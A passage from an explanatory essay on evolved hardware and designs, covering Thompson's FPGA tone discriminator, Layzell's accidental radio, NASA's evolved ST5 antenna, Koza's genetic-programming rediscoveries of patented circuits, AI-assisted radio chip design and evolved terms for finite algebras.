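| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional dips | Roughly a copy of the input |
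| 1,100 | Almost steady 5 volts | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, very irregular | Mostly low, very irregular |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | 0 volts, with rare spikes | 5 volts, with rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 volts | Steady 5 volts |

The best of the first 50 circuits ignored its input and scored above zero only because of noise in the measurement. Evolution then took a route that an engineer would hardly have followed. By generation 1,100 the output for 1 kHz was nearly perfect, but 300 generations later it was irregular again, presumably because the new circuits separated the two averages better. Later the high and low outputs swapped, which did not affect the score.

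Thompson writes that the waveforms around generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The transistors in a logic cell amplify so strongly that the cell's output normally goes straight to fully high or fully low. Digital designers treat these as the only two states and follow rules that keep the cells out of the range in between. The evolved circuit broke those rules by having many feedback loops and no clock. It ran on a digital chip but was an analogue circuit, whose voltages could vary continuously.

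### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that could carry a signal to the output, which eliminated about half the circuit. A program then picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. It kept the cell fixed unless the score fell, and repeated this to build the largest possible set of fixed cells. For a few cells, the effect of fixing them was too small for the automatic test to detect, so Thompson watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

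Thirty-two working cells remained, and some of them had no path to the output. When Thompson held one of these unconnected cells in the top left corner at a constant value, the effect was slight, such as a stray pulse or a short delay before the output changed. But when he did the same to one at the bottom right, the circuit worked much worse. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

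Later measurements explained part of this. The unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and they slightly change the delays on those paths. How the circuit measures time is harder to explain. Whenever the input goes high, the circuit settles into a fixed state within tens of nanoseconds and then appears inactive. Yet the output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, so something must have stored how long the input was high. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) mentions parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to hold a little charge, as a possible explanation. Neither a simulation nor a version of the circuit made from separate chips reproduced the effect.

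People can explain most of the circuit but not what keeps time in it. Unlike the missing explanation for Wolfram's axiom, the missing piece here is a physical fact about the chip, which a better measurement might reveal.

### Temperature and position

The chip's temperature was about 31 °C ± 5 °C during evolution, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. It also handled frequencies not included in the test. Its output was a steady 5 volts above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below about 1.6 kHz, and it pulsed at frequencies in between.

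Heating or cooling the chip shifted these limits. When Thompson heated it to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone rose to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. He was not surprised, because the circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its components, which depends on temperature.

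He then loaded the final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, so it did depend on its exact position. Another circuit in the population was within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations the population fully recovered. When he moved the new population back, its best circuit also got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

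The circuit worked across the lab's ten-degree temperature range, and its faults just outside that range were slight. Popular accounts tend to make it sound more fragile. A reader's comment under Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) claims that a one-degree change in room temperature "throws it off". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, is closer to the truth but still describes the circuit as working only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

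Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gets several other details wrong:

- It describes a chip with only 100 cells. The chip had 4,096, of which the experiment used 100.
- It counts 37 working cells instead of 32, perhaps by adding five unconnected cells to a total that already included them.
- It reports that disabling any one of the unconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. For most of them the effect was small.
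- It gives a success rate of "more than 50%" at generation 1,400. Thompson measured voltages and gave no success rates, and a circuit with a constant output would already be right for one tone out of two.

The circuit did work less well on other chips of the same type, as the article says, but this was found in later tests. In 1996 Thompson only raised the question. Blue Sky on Mars' *Genetically Created Analog Circuits* (2001) quotes the *New Scientist* line that he "does not know how it works". That is still true of the timing, but no longer of the rest of the circuit.

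### Why people do not design circuits this way

Thompson's explanation starts from the limits of human designers. To design such a circuit on paper, a person would need equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it, and would have to consider all of them at every stage. Since this is impractical, engineers divide a system into parts they can understand separately, and restrict how the parts affect each other so that they can understand the interactions too. They then treat each group of parts as a single part of a larger system and repeat the process.

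*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) describes how conventional digital design excludes some useful circuits. A digital designer treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Real transistors pass through intermediate voltages while they switch, so the designer adds a clock, which stops each part of the circuit from influencing the rest until it has settled. The clock makes the real circuit behave as the on/off model predicts, but it also rules out every circuit that would make good use of the intermediate voltages. A genetic algorithm that changes real hardware and measures the result does not use the model, so it doesn't need the restrictions that make the model accurate.

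They had already evolved a small robot controller on this principle. It used echo pulses from two sonars to drive two motors so that the robot avoided walls, and it needed 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). They thought the controller could be this small partly because the algorithm could also adjust aspects of the timing that a designer would normally fix in advance.

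The explanation fits the unconnected cells well. Someone following the engineers' rules would have prevented cells from affecting each other through the power supply, and so could not have used the effect. It also explains why the circuit was hard to analyse. Engineers usually understand a device by asking what each part is for, and nothing required the evolved circuit to have parts with separate purposes.

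Still, people do sometimes use the physics of their components directly. Thompson cites Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" of 1949, which behaved in complicated ways with very few valves and relays, and Carver Mead's analogue chips, which exploit what semiconductor structures naturally do. The tone detector is also strange partly because of the task Thompson chose. An engineer who simply wanted to tell two tones apart would use a clock, so the fair comparison is with an engineer who isn't allowed one. Thompson thought this engineer would need considerably more silicon, but conceded that the claim was "open to attack from genius designers".

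The 1996 experiment did not run the same algorithm both with and without the engineers' rules, which would have tested the explanation directly. Thompson and colleagues also left open whether evolution needs modules of its own. If a design has fairly independent parts, a mutation can improve one without upsetting the others, so a search might favour modules for reasons unrelated to human understanding. They expected that any such modules could look very different from an engineer's.

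### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, evolved circuits from even simpler parts. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) describes a test board he built, on which a computer can connect plug-in components through about 1,500 electronic switches. In one set of experiments, the components were ten transistors and the goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth without any input signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but Layzell supplied no capacitors.

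Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing circuits that oscillated within 1% of the target frequency with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell could not say exactly how these circuits work. When they swapped the transistors for others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Simulated versions of the circuits, which included all the parasitic capacitance they expected, did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly play a part, but only the signals going into and out of them can be measured.

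Some other circuits had high scores but did not oscillate stably. Their success makes sense in light of the fitness function. If *a* is the amplitude of the output and *f* its frequency in hertz, the score was

a + k · (lowest f ÷ highest f) · (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

where k is a constant and the lowest and highest values come from 20 readings. A circuit at a steady 25 kHz gets full marks for frequency, and one at a steady 20 kHz gets 80% of them. A circuit whose frequency varies during the test loses marks through the ratio. At 60 Hz or below, the score is just *a*, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains earns nothing for frequency.

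Layzell rewarded amplitude because ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary runs he had given credit only for oscillation, and the search could not get started, so he rewarded any output, even noise. This favoured amplifiers, which was a sensible first step, since a typical oscillator is an amplifier that feeds part of its output back into its input. But an amplifier can also amplify a signal from another source.

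On an oscilloscope, the suspicious circuits showed signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Each test took readings for only 2 milliseconds, and the waves were steady enough over that time for the circuits to score well.

The amplitude term led the search towards amplifiers, but it can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the formula rewarded the frequency of whatever signal appeared at the output, and the test didn't check whether the circuit had generated that signal itself. Layzell presumably never thought of this as a separate requirement, because an ordinary oscillator generates the signal it outputs.

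To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed up when someone brought a hand close, and it fell again if the person was earthed. This supports the claim that the input drew almost no current, but the claim that the circuits picked up radio signals from the computers is an inference. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" the circuits had amplified these signals, and they do not describe a test with the computers switched off.

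They saw the circuit as more than a failed oscillator because the search had produced a sensor that nobody had specified. They knew of only one comparable earlier device. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, and threads of iron grew between the electrodes. He rewarded useful growth with more current, and in about half a day he trained one system to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone.

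Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced either device, because a programmer has to decide beforehand which physical influences to include. Their argument is convincing for any practical simulation, since nobody simulating ten transistors would have thought to include radio emissions from the computer next to them. Designs evolved in simulation, such as NASA's antenna, can still be surprising, but only in ways that the simulator's physics allows.

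Bird and Layzell describe the evolved radio as "epistemically autonomous", meaning that it determined its own relation to the world and its own knowledge of it. That description seems too strong for a circuit of ten transistors and some switches. A person would have to recognise the radio waves as a useful source of a steady signal before building a receiver for them. In Layzell's experiment, some circuits happened to receive the waves and scored better than others, so the algorithm kept them.

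### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

Laboratory equipment could also become part of a circuit. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was observing them with. The oscilloscope provided a path to 0 volts through its resistance of 10 million ohms. He confirmed this by simulating the circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, which worked.

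Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering. The circuits did not need the iron, since Bird and Layzell report that they worked again after reloading, whether it was on or off. They failed, however, if the computer set the switches in a different order while loading them. Oscillation probably depended on some starting condition, such as a charge left in the right place, which only a particular order of switching produced. Unplugging the iron probably caused a tiny disturbance in the supply voltage, which was enough to upset the oscillation.

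In each of these cases, the experimenters were interested only in the circuit, but they scored it together with everything connected to it or near it. As long as the oscilloscope stayed plugged in, they could not see its contribution, because it was connected during every candidate's test.

### Repeating the experiments on modern chips

Research on evolving circuits directly on FPGAs nearly stopped around 2000. Some researchers have blamed the slow tests and the difficulty of scaling up to larger circuits. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) attributes the decline more to Xilinx discontinuing the series of chips Thompson had used. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit in those chips did, whereas later FPGAs usually had secret or encrypted configuration formats. In 2015 hobbyists and researchers decoded the format of a cheap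 modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, which made such experiments possible again.

Whitley and colleagues first checked how much supposedly identical chips differ. They hand-designed a simple oscillator made of a long chain of logic blocks and loaded it onto four boards in the same room. The frequencies were 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. In a conventional digital design, a clock would mask such differences.

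Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator of their own. The fitness function counted how many times the output rose past 2 volts in one second and compared the count with a target. After 100 generations the best circuit had the highest possible score, but its voltage stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, and the equipment counted each recovery as a pulse. In later measurements the count was off by as much as 100 a second. They suggest, among other explanations, that one second may be too short a test to enforce a stable rhythm. The fitness function also did not measure spacing, so evenly spaced pulses scored no higher than the same number of uneven ones.

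This circuit was far more sensitive than Thompson's. It produced no measurable output on two other chips of the same model, and on a third it produced a stronger signal at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to 0 volts. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, the chip produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. The circuit recovered both times at its normal temperature. Tests with the handmade oscillator had shown that the chips differ by a few per cent, so the evolved circuit must have depended on properties that barely affected the handmade one.

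In July 2022, another group replicated Thompson's tone discriminator experiment on an iCE40, using a mapping from his old chip to the new one (*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, 2022). Their system could load over 130 times more circuits per second than previous approaches. The original result therefore did not depend on one unusual type of chip. Others can now try similar experiments with free software such as *BitstreamEvolution*, and Whitley (2024) continued the work in a dissertation, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry*.

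### Varying the test conditions

Thompson proposed a remedy for this dependence in 1996. He would take about ten chips from different batches, keep them at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score every candidate on all of them. Exploiting a quirk of one chip would then add little to a candidate's score, because it would help on only one test in ten. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer. He thought there was good reason to expect this to work, but he could not guarantee it because no set of tests can include every combination of conditions.

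Bird and Layzell similarly argue that organisms in very stable environments often depend on narrow specialisations, and that general solutions appear only where conditions vary. But they warn that restricting evolution to make circuits easier to understand gives up the possible advantages of unconventional designs. The unconnected cells and the radio both came from letting the algorithm use whatever physical effects were available.

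Varying the position of a circuit has since had some success. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, evolved circuits on a chip with 256 configurable transistors to steer a robot using a poor camera. In some experiments they required a circuit to work in several areas of the chip, and evolution found circuits that did. All the areas were on one chip, so this is less than Thompson had planned, but it removes the dependence on position that had lowered his tone detector's score by 7%.

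## An evolved NASA antenna and evolved copies of patented circuits

An antenna that NASA flew in 2006 evolved in a simulation, unlike Thompson's and Layzell's circuits, but it still doesn't look like anything an engineer would draw. John Koza's group also evolved circuits in simulation, and some of them were inventions that people had already patented.

### What the antenna had to do

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three satellites on 22 March 2006 to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each satellite was about half a metre across, weighed 25 kilograms with its fuel, and had one antenna on top and one underneath. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who evolved an antenna for the mission, list the original requirements:

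- It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.
- It had to transmit at 8,470 MHz, receive at about 7,209 MHz, and produce circularly polarized waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel.
- Its gain had to be at least 0 decibels in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis. Gain compares an antenna with an imaginary one that radiates equally in all directions, and 0 decibels means equally strong.
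- It had to reflect little power back into the transmitter. Engineers measure this with a ratio that is 1 for a perfect match. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving, which correspond to losing about 1% and 4% of the power.

A wide beam is hard to combine with good performance at two frequencies this far apart.

### Growing a wire from instructions

*Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes the team's two search programs: a genetic algorithm, which produced antennas with unbranched arms, and a genetic programming system, whose antennas could have branching arms.

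In the second program, a candidate is a tree of building instructions. "Forward" adds a straight piece of wire of a given length, and three "rotate" instructions change the direction of the next piece. Suppose the tree starts with "forward 1 cm" and then splits into two branches, one with "rotate 40 degrees" and "forward 2 cm", the other with "rotate −40 degrees" and "forward 1 cm". Both branches continue from the end of the first wire, so the arm forks. If crossover replaces one branch, a whole section of the arm changes. For each candidate, the program built one arm inside a quarter of the available space and then added three copies, turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

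A simulator then calculated how the antenna would radiate. Lohn and colleagues cite the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, a program from Lawrence Livermore Laboratory. It divides a wire into short segments and calculates the current in each, including the effects of the other segments.

The score was the product of three numbers, and lower was better. The first measured reflected power. It strongly rewarded getting below the limits of 1.2 and 1.5, weakly rewarded going a little further, and gave no benefit for going below 1.1. The second measured how far the gain was from the desired values, at 5-degree intervals. The third was the number of directions in which the gain was below the minimum. SpaceNews reports that the first design took about 10 hours of computing.

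### A new orbit

While that antenna was going through its flight tests, a change of launch vehicle moved the satellites' planned orbit from about 35,000 km up to a much lower altitude. NASA added a requirement that the gain within 40 degrees of the axis be at least −5 decibels, or about a third of the strength of the imaginary uniform antenna.

An antenna with four identical arms couldn't do this because it sends nothing straight up. Currents that flow along the axis don't radiate in that direction, and the sideways currents in opposite arms flow in opposite directions, so their waves cancel. The team therefore switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to build precisely enough.

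They changed the score as well. In the new version, each direction had a target gain and a minimum, and the penalty depended on where the calculated gain fell:

- at or above the target: 0
- between the minimum and the target: target − gain
- below the minimum: (target − minimum) + 3 · (minimum − gain)

For most directions, the target was 2 decibels and the minimum was 0. A gain of 1 decibel received a penalty of 1 point, while a gain of −1 received 2 + 3, or 5 points. The program multiplied each penalty by a weight and added up the results. At the transmitting frequency, the weights were 3 to 4 between 40 and 80 degrees from the axis but only 0.4 closer to it.

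The score differed from NASA's requirements. Near the axis, NASA would accept −5 decibels, while the score used a target of 2 but hardly penalised designs that missed it. Between 40 and 80 degrees, the score's target was higher than NASA's, which left a safety margin. The engineers had to judge how to turn a list of limits into one number that would guide the search well. They also replaced the count of failing directions with a measure of how much the gain varied around the axis, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute and the signal had to stay steady.

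Within a month they had evolved a new antenna, ST5-33-142-7, and built a prototype. Tests in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the new requirements. Each of the three satellites carried a copy, and these were the first evolved hardware in space.

### Was it better than the contractor's antenna?

NASA had also hired a contractor, who designed a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound into spirals. The people who evolved the ST5 antenna have compared the two in three different ways. In the abstract of a 2004 award entry for the work, Hornby called the antennas "comparable in performance", but wrote further down that only the evolved one met the mission requirements. Hornby, Lohn and Linden wrote in the abstract of *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011) that both of their first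 antennas had outperformed the contractor's.

The first two statements can both be true. The gain requirement set a minimum for every direction, so an antenna with a gain of −0.5 decibels in a few directions would fail it, even if it were otherwise about as good as one that never drops below 0. This seems the most likely explanation, although the award entry doesn't specify which requirement the contractor's antenna missed, or by how much.

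"Comparable" is harder to reconcile with the efficiency measurements that Linden and colleagues made on a mock-up of the satellite. Efficiency is the share of the supplied power that an antenna radiates:

| Antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two contractor's antennas | 38% |
| One of each | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

Two evolved antennas thus radiated a share of their power almost two and a half times as large as two of the contractor's did. Since each satellite carried only one evolved antenna, the 80% for the mixed pair is probably closest to what NASA flew. That is uncertain, because the published plot for the mixed pair uses a different evolved design, ST5-104.33.

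The evolved antenna had only small ripples in its gain between 40 and 80 degrees and needed no phasing circuit, the electronics that feed the four wires of a helical antenna at slightly different times. It took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the helical antenna.

The evolved antenna was better on most of the published measures, but all of these comparisons come from the people who evolved it. The efficiency figures may also overstate its advantage, because the contractor had worked to the original requirements.

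### What is non-human about a bent wire?

NASA's *Evolved Antenna* explains the antenna's odd shape by saying that most human antenna designers "would never think of such a design". The design is therefore non-human-like in the first sense, meaning unlike what people produce. The search also differed from an engineer's, but mainly in scale. Linden and colleagues describe it as automated "cut-and-try engineering", which goes through millions of designs, far more than an engineer would consider.

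The antenna's behaviour is better understood than the timing of Thompson's circuit. The simulator predicted it from the ordinary laws of electromagnetism before anyone built the antenna, and the chamber tests agreed with the prediction well enough for NASA to fly the antenna. The team also knew from symmetry alone why their first antenna would fail in the new orbit.

Nobody can give a reason for each bend in the evolved antenna. In a helix, the four wires carry the same signal a quarter of a cycle apart, which makes the field rotate, and a student can learn this in a few minutes. In the evolved antenna, the rotation comes from all the bends together. Moving one changes the currents everywhere else, so no bend has a separate function. The only explanation for where the wire turns is that this combination of bends scored well in the simulator.

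The strange look also depended on what the engineers let the search vary. For a planned communications satellite, TDRS-C, the same team restricted the search to a crossed-element Yagi, a row of metal crosses related to the old rooftop television aerial. Each candidate was a fixed-length list of numbers that set the antenna's height and the size and spacing of the crosses, so any result would have been recognisable as a Yagi. The search still found a useful design, which met the specifications for both antenna types NASA had asked for.

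### Results that compete with human ones

The award that Hornby applied for was for "human-competitive" results, and the ST5 antenna won gold. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, gives eight criteria, any one of which is enough. For example, a result qualifies if it:

- was patented in the past or would be patentable now
- is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people had kept improving on
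- is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of the fact that a machine produced it
- wins a regulated competition against people or programs written by people

The criteria concern how good a result is, not whether it resembles human work, so an exact copy of an old patent and an antenna that no engineer would have drawn both qualify.

Koza counted 76 such results from genetic programming by 2010, and 31 of them involved patents. In 29 of these, the evolved design either infringed an existing patent or did the same job as a patented invention. One of those patented inventions dated from the nineteenth century, 21 from the twentieth and seven from the twenty-first. The other two of the 31 results were new inventions.

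These counts include only successes, so they don't show how often runs failed. The experimenters also chose problems they knew somebody had solved. Still, 29 matches are too many to dismiss as luck, and some are very close.

### How a circuit grows from a tree

A circuit has loops, so it doesn't fit naturally into a tree. Koza's group got around this by evolving instructions for building circuits, much as the NASA team evolved instructions for bending wire. Construction starts from a very simple circuit, often a single wire that the instructions can modify. In simplified form, the first part of a filter could grow like this:

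1. A wire connects the signal source to the output.
2. A "series" instruction splits it into two wires, end to end.
3. A component instruction turns the first wire into an inductor (a coil).
4. Another instruction connects the point between the two wires to ground, and a further one puts a capacitor into the connection.
5. The second wire is still modifiable, so the same instructions can add another inductor and capacitor.

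The computer then lists every component and its connections in a table, the usual input for circuit simulation software, and the simulator calculates what the circuit does. Koza stresses that the instructions contain only the basic information engineers use to describe a circuit, so nobody had to supply rules about what makes a good filter.

### Campbell's filter, seventy-nine years later

The goal of one 1996 run was to produce a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first random generation had a single capacitor between the signal and ground. Capacitors conduct high frequencies more easily than low ones, so this one diverted a little of the high-frequency signal to ground.

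Runs typically start with such a simple circuit. A random circuit with two capacitors and two inductors works only if all four are suitably placed and have compatible values, and Koza notes that this becomes extremely unlikely as the number of parts grows. A single capacitor is almost useless as a filter, but it scores better than nothing, and evolution can add to it.

The best circuit at the end of the run was a ladder with seven rungs. Each rung had a capacitor to ground, like the one in the first generation, and an inductor in the signal path to hold back high frequencies. This design infringes a patent George Campbell of American Telephone and Telegraph received in 1917.

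Every part of the ladder has an obvious purpose, unlike the bends in the antenna. Far above the frequency where the filter starts to block, each doubling of the frequency reduces the signal by a factor of about 4 per rung, or about 4⁷ (16,384) for seven rungs. An engineer can add a rung to block high frequencies more sharply, and the search seems to have improved its circuits in much the same way. Crossover probably helped, because it can copy the branch of a tree that builds a rung.

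So in this case only the search was non-human-like. A person had already found the answer, and any electronics student can explain it. Koza's list also includes rediscoveries of filter sections that Otto Zobel patented in 1925 and of part of an amplifier that Sidney Darlington patented in 1953. *Synthesis of a Crossover Filter* describes another match with Zobel's patent, in which the task was to send low frequencies to one output and high frequencies to another, as a loudspeaker system does for its woofer and tweeter. Thompson and colleagues had wondered whether evolution would produce modules of its own, and in this case it did, because the search divided the problem into parts without being told to.

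### When the match was not exact

Close copies were less common in two later sets of experiments. Koza's group tried to match six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, and six optical lens systems patented between 1940 and 2000. Only one evolved design in each set infringed the original patent. The infringed lens patent was Albert Konig's 1940 patent for an eyepiece. That run started from a single lens that roughly focused the light and ended with a four-lens system.

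Some of the other ten designs used the same scientific principle as the patent but arranged it differently enough to avoid infringement. Others didn't resemble the original invention at all. Koza attributes this to the fact that a patent describes one solution among many, and the search isn't biased toward the one a person thought of. The inventor may also have considered things that the fitness function leaves out. This explanation seems right for a complicated lens or circuit, but there may be few other good designs for a simple filter built from capacitors and inductors.

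### Penalising a resemblance to earlier designs

Unless the fitness function rewards originality, nothing steers the search away from old designs. In *Genetic Programming as a Darwinian Invention Machine*, Koza, Bennett and Stiffelman (1999) imagined themselves in the period just before 1928, when Campbell's ladder was known but Wilhelm Cauer had not yet invented the elliptic filter, which does a similar job with a different arrangement of parts. They scored each candidate on how well it filtered and how little it resembled Campbell's ladder. The search produced a filter that was technically equivalent to Cauer's and lacked the key characteristics of Campbell's.

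Their patent on the method, *Method and apparatus for designing structures*, describes a program that simulates each candidate, measures how much its structure differs from that of the reference design, and combines this measure with the candidate's performance score. In the version covered by the first claim, the starting population includes at least one candidate that shares a feature with the reference design, so the search begins near the old invention and has to move away from it.

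The result is impressive, but the experimenters already knew that a good filter without Campbell's ladder existed. Penalising resemblance to every known design might produce nothing that works. A person also has to decide which features count as "key", because otherwise a search could avoid the penalty by making a trivial change to the ladder.

The two new inventions on Koza's list are a better test because there was no known answer to match. Both involve controllers, which keep a motor or furnace, for example, at a chosen setting. A common type, the PID controller, reacts to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. One invention is a set of rules for choosing the strengths of these three reactions, and the other is a group of non-PID controllers. Both outperformed controllers tuned with the widely used Ziegler–Nichols rules, and Koza's group received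 a US patent in 2005.

These results needed far more computing than the early experiments. Koza's first machine, which he used until 1994, produced no human-competitive results. By 2000 his group had a cluster of 1,000 computers that was about 13,900 times as fast, and the patented inventions came from 29-day runs on that cluster.

### Radio chips from a neural network and an evolutionary search

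In the antenna and filter experiments, the computer had to simulate every candidate, which is slow when the physics is complicated. A newer method avoids most of this simulation. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published it in *Nature Communications* on 30 December 2024, according to SciTechDaily.

A radio chip combines ordinary circuits with metal structures that guide or radiate waves, such as antennas, filters and power splitters. Sengupta explains in a post on the MathWorks blog that engineers usually assemble these elements piece by piece so that the signal flows as they want. The new method starts from the desired behaviour and looks for a shape that produces it. Live Science's *Humans cannot really understand them* says that the method treats the chip as a single object and need not build it from familiar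 elements.

An evolutionary algorithm proposes the shapes, as in the ST5 project, but a neural network estimates how each shape would behave, including how much of a signal entering at one connection would come out at the others. *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* outlines the procedure. Using a trained network is much faster than running a full simulation. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that work that once took skilled engineers weeks now takes hours.

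The drawback is that the search favours whatever the network rates highly, and the network could be wrong about shapes unlike those in its training data. Simulators can also be wrong, as Layzell's oscillators showed, but their errors come from physics that somebody left out, while a network can also make errors about physics that its training data covered. This makes it important that the team manufactured a handful of the designs and found that they worked.

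Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that the structures look random and that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Taken literally, "cannot really understand" is too strong, because the structures obey the same laws of electromagnetism as the ST5 antenna and engineers can simulate or measure any of them. He presumably means that people can't look at the pattern and tell what each part is for, or predict what it will do. Several news outlets repeat the claim that a human mind would be unlikely to produce such designs, but they all rely on Sengupta, so this is one expert's opinion about his own team's work.

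Headlines about an "AI-designed chip" also overstate the 2024 work, since Sengupta named the design of entire wireless chips as a goal for future research. In August 2025, Princeton University announced that he would lead a nearly $10 million project to automate more of the process (*Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*). According to AInauten's *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn’t Even Imagine*, his team has since used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to choose a chip's overall architecture and component settings as well as its metal structures. Some of the generated layouts match or exceed conventional ones, according to Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss*.

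## Evolved formulas for finite algebras

Koza's group often evolved designs that people had already invented. Genetic programming has also produced formulas in pure mathematics that mathematicians knew must exist but had no practical way to write down. *Genetic Programming for Finite Algebras* (Spector, Clark and colleagues, 2008) reports such formulas for six small algebras.

Each of these algebras is a finite magma, so a multiplication table describes it completely. This one, called A1, has three elements:

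| | 0 on the right | 1 on the right | 2 on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 on the left** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **1 on the left** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2 on the left** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The order matters, since 0·2 = 2 but 2·0 = 0. The numbers are only labels. A term is a formula built from variables and the operation, such as x·(x·x). To see what a term does, work out its value for every choice of the variables. Here is (x·x)·(x·(x·x)), with s as short for x·x:

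| x | s = x·x | x·s | s·(x·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The result is always 1, so this term expresses the constant 1. The other constants follow, because 1·1 = 0 and 0·0 = 2.

### What a discriminator term settles

The discriminator is the operation d(x, y, z) that returns z if x and y are equal, and x otherwise. A discriminator term for an algebra is a term that computes this operation for every x, y and z in the algebra.

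Such a term lets the algebra express a full "if … then … otherwise". The expression d(d(x, y, z), d(x, y, w), w) is z when x = y and w when x ≠ y. If x = y, it becomes d(z, w, w), which is z whether or not z and w are equal. If x ≠ y, it becomes d(x, x, w), which is w.

With this and the three constants, A1 can express any operation on its elements. For example, "if x = 0 then 1, otherwise if x = 1 then 0, otherwise 2" swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 2 alone. Operations on more variables need more nesting. Algebraists call an algebra primal if its terms can express every operation on its elements.

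NAND is primal too, and a person can construct a discriminator term for it from the meaning of the operation:

(x·(y·y))·(z·((x·x)·y))

As logic, this is "(x and not y) or (z and (x or not y))". If x and y are equal, the first part is false and "x or not y" is true, so the value is z. If x and y differ, the value is x, because the first part is true when only x is true, and both parts are false when only y is true.

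A1 has no such meaning to help. After a few easy checks on the table, a theorem by G. Rousseau shows that A1 is primal and so must have a discriminator term, but the theorem doesn't help anyone find that term. Clark and Spector (2018), in *Evolution of algebraic terms 3*, call the theorem "one of those strange and wonderful results of mathematics".

Spector's group also looked for terms that have to meet weaker requirements. A Mal'cev term m satisfies m(x, x, y) = y and m(y, x, x) = y. In the algebra of light switches, x·(y·z) is a Mal'cev term, because flipping the same switches twice changes nothing. A majority term returns whichever element appears at least twice among its three inputs. Algebraists want these terms because they give a family of related algebras useful properties.

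### The search

For a discriminator term on three elements, the fitness function tested all 27 combinations of x, y and z and added up the errors. If each wrong value counts as one error, the variable x alone makes only six. It is right in the 18 cases where x and y differ and in the three where all the inputs are equal. The difficulty is correcting the other six cases without introducing errors in these 21. Since the test includes every possible input, a term with no errors is certainly correct. Having no errors did not guarantee this for the formulas fitted to five data points in the first section.

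Spector and colleagues mostly used ordinary tree-based genetic programming. They also tried PushGP, which evolves sequences of instructions instead of trees, and several changes to selection. In one of these, the candidates sat in a circle and could only have parents from nearby. In another, an error cost up to twice as much if few candidates in the previous generation had got that case right. These are their discriminator terms for the five three-element algebras, with a rough count of the candidates each run went through:

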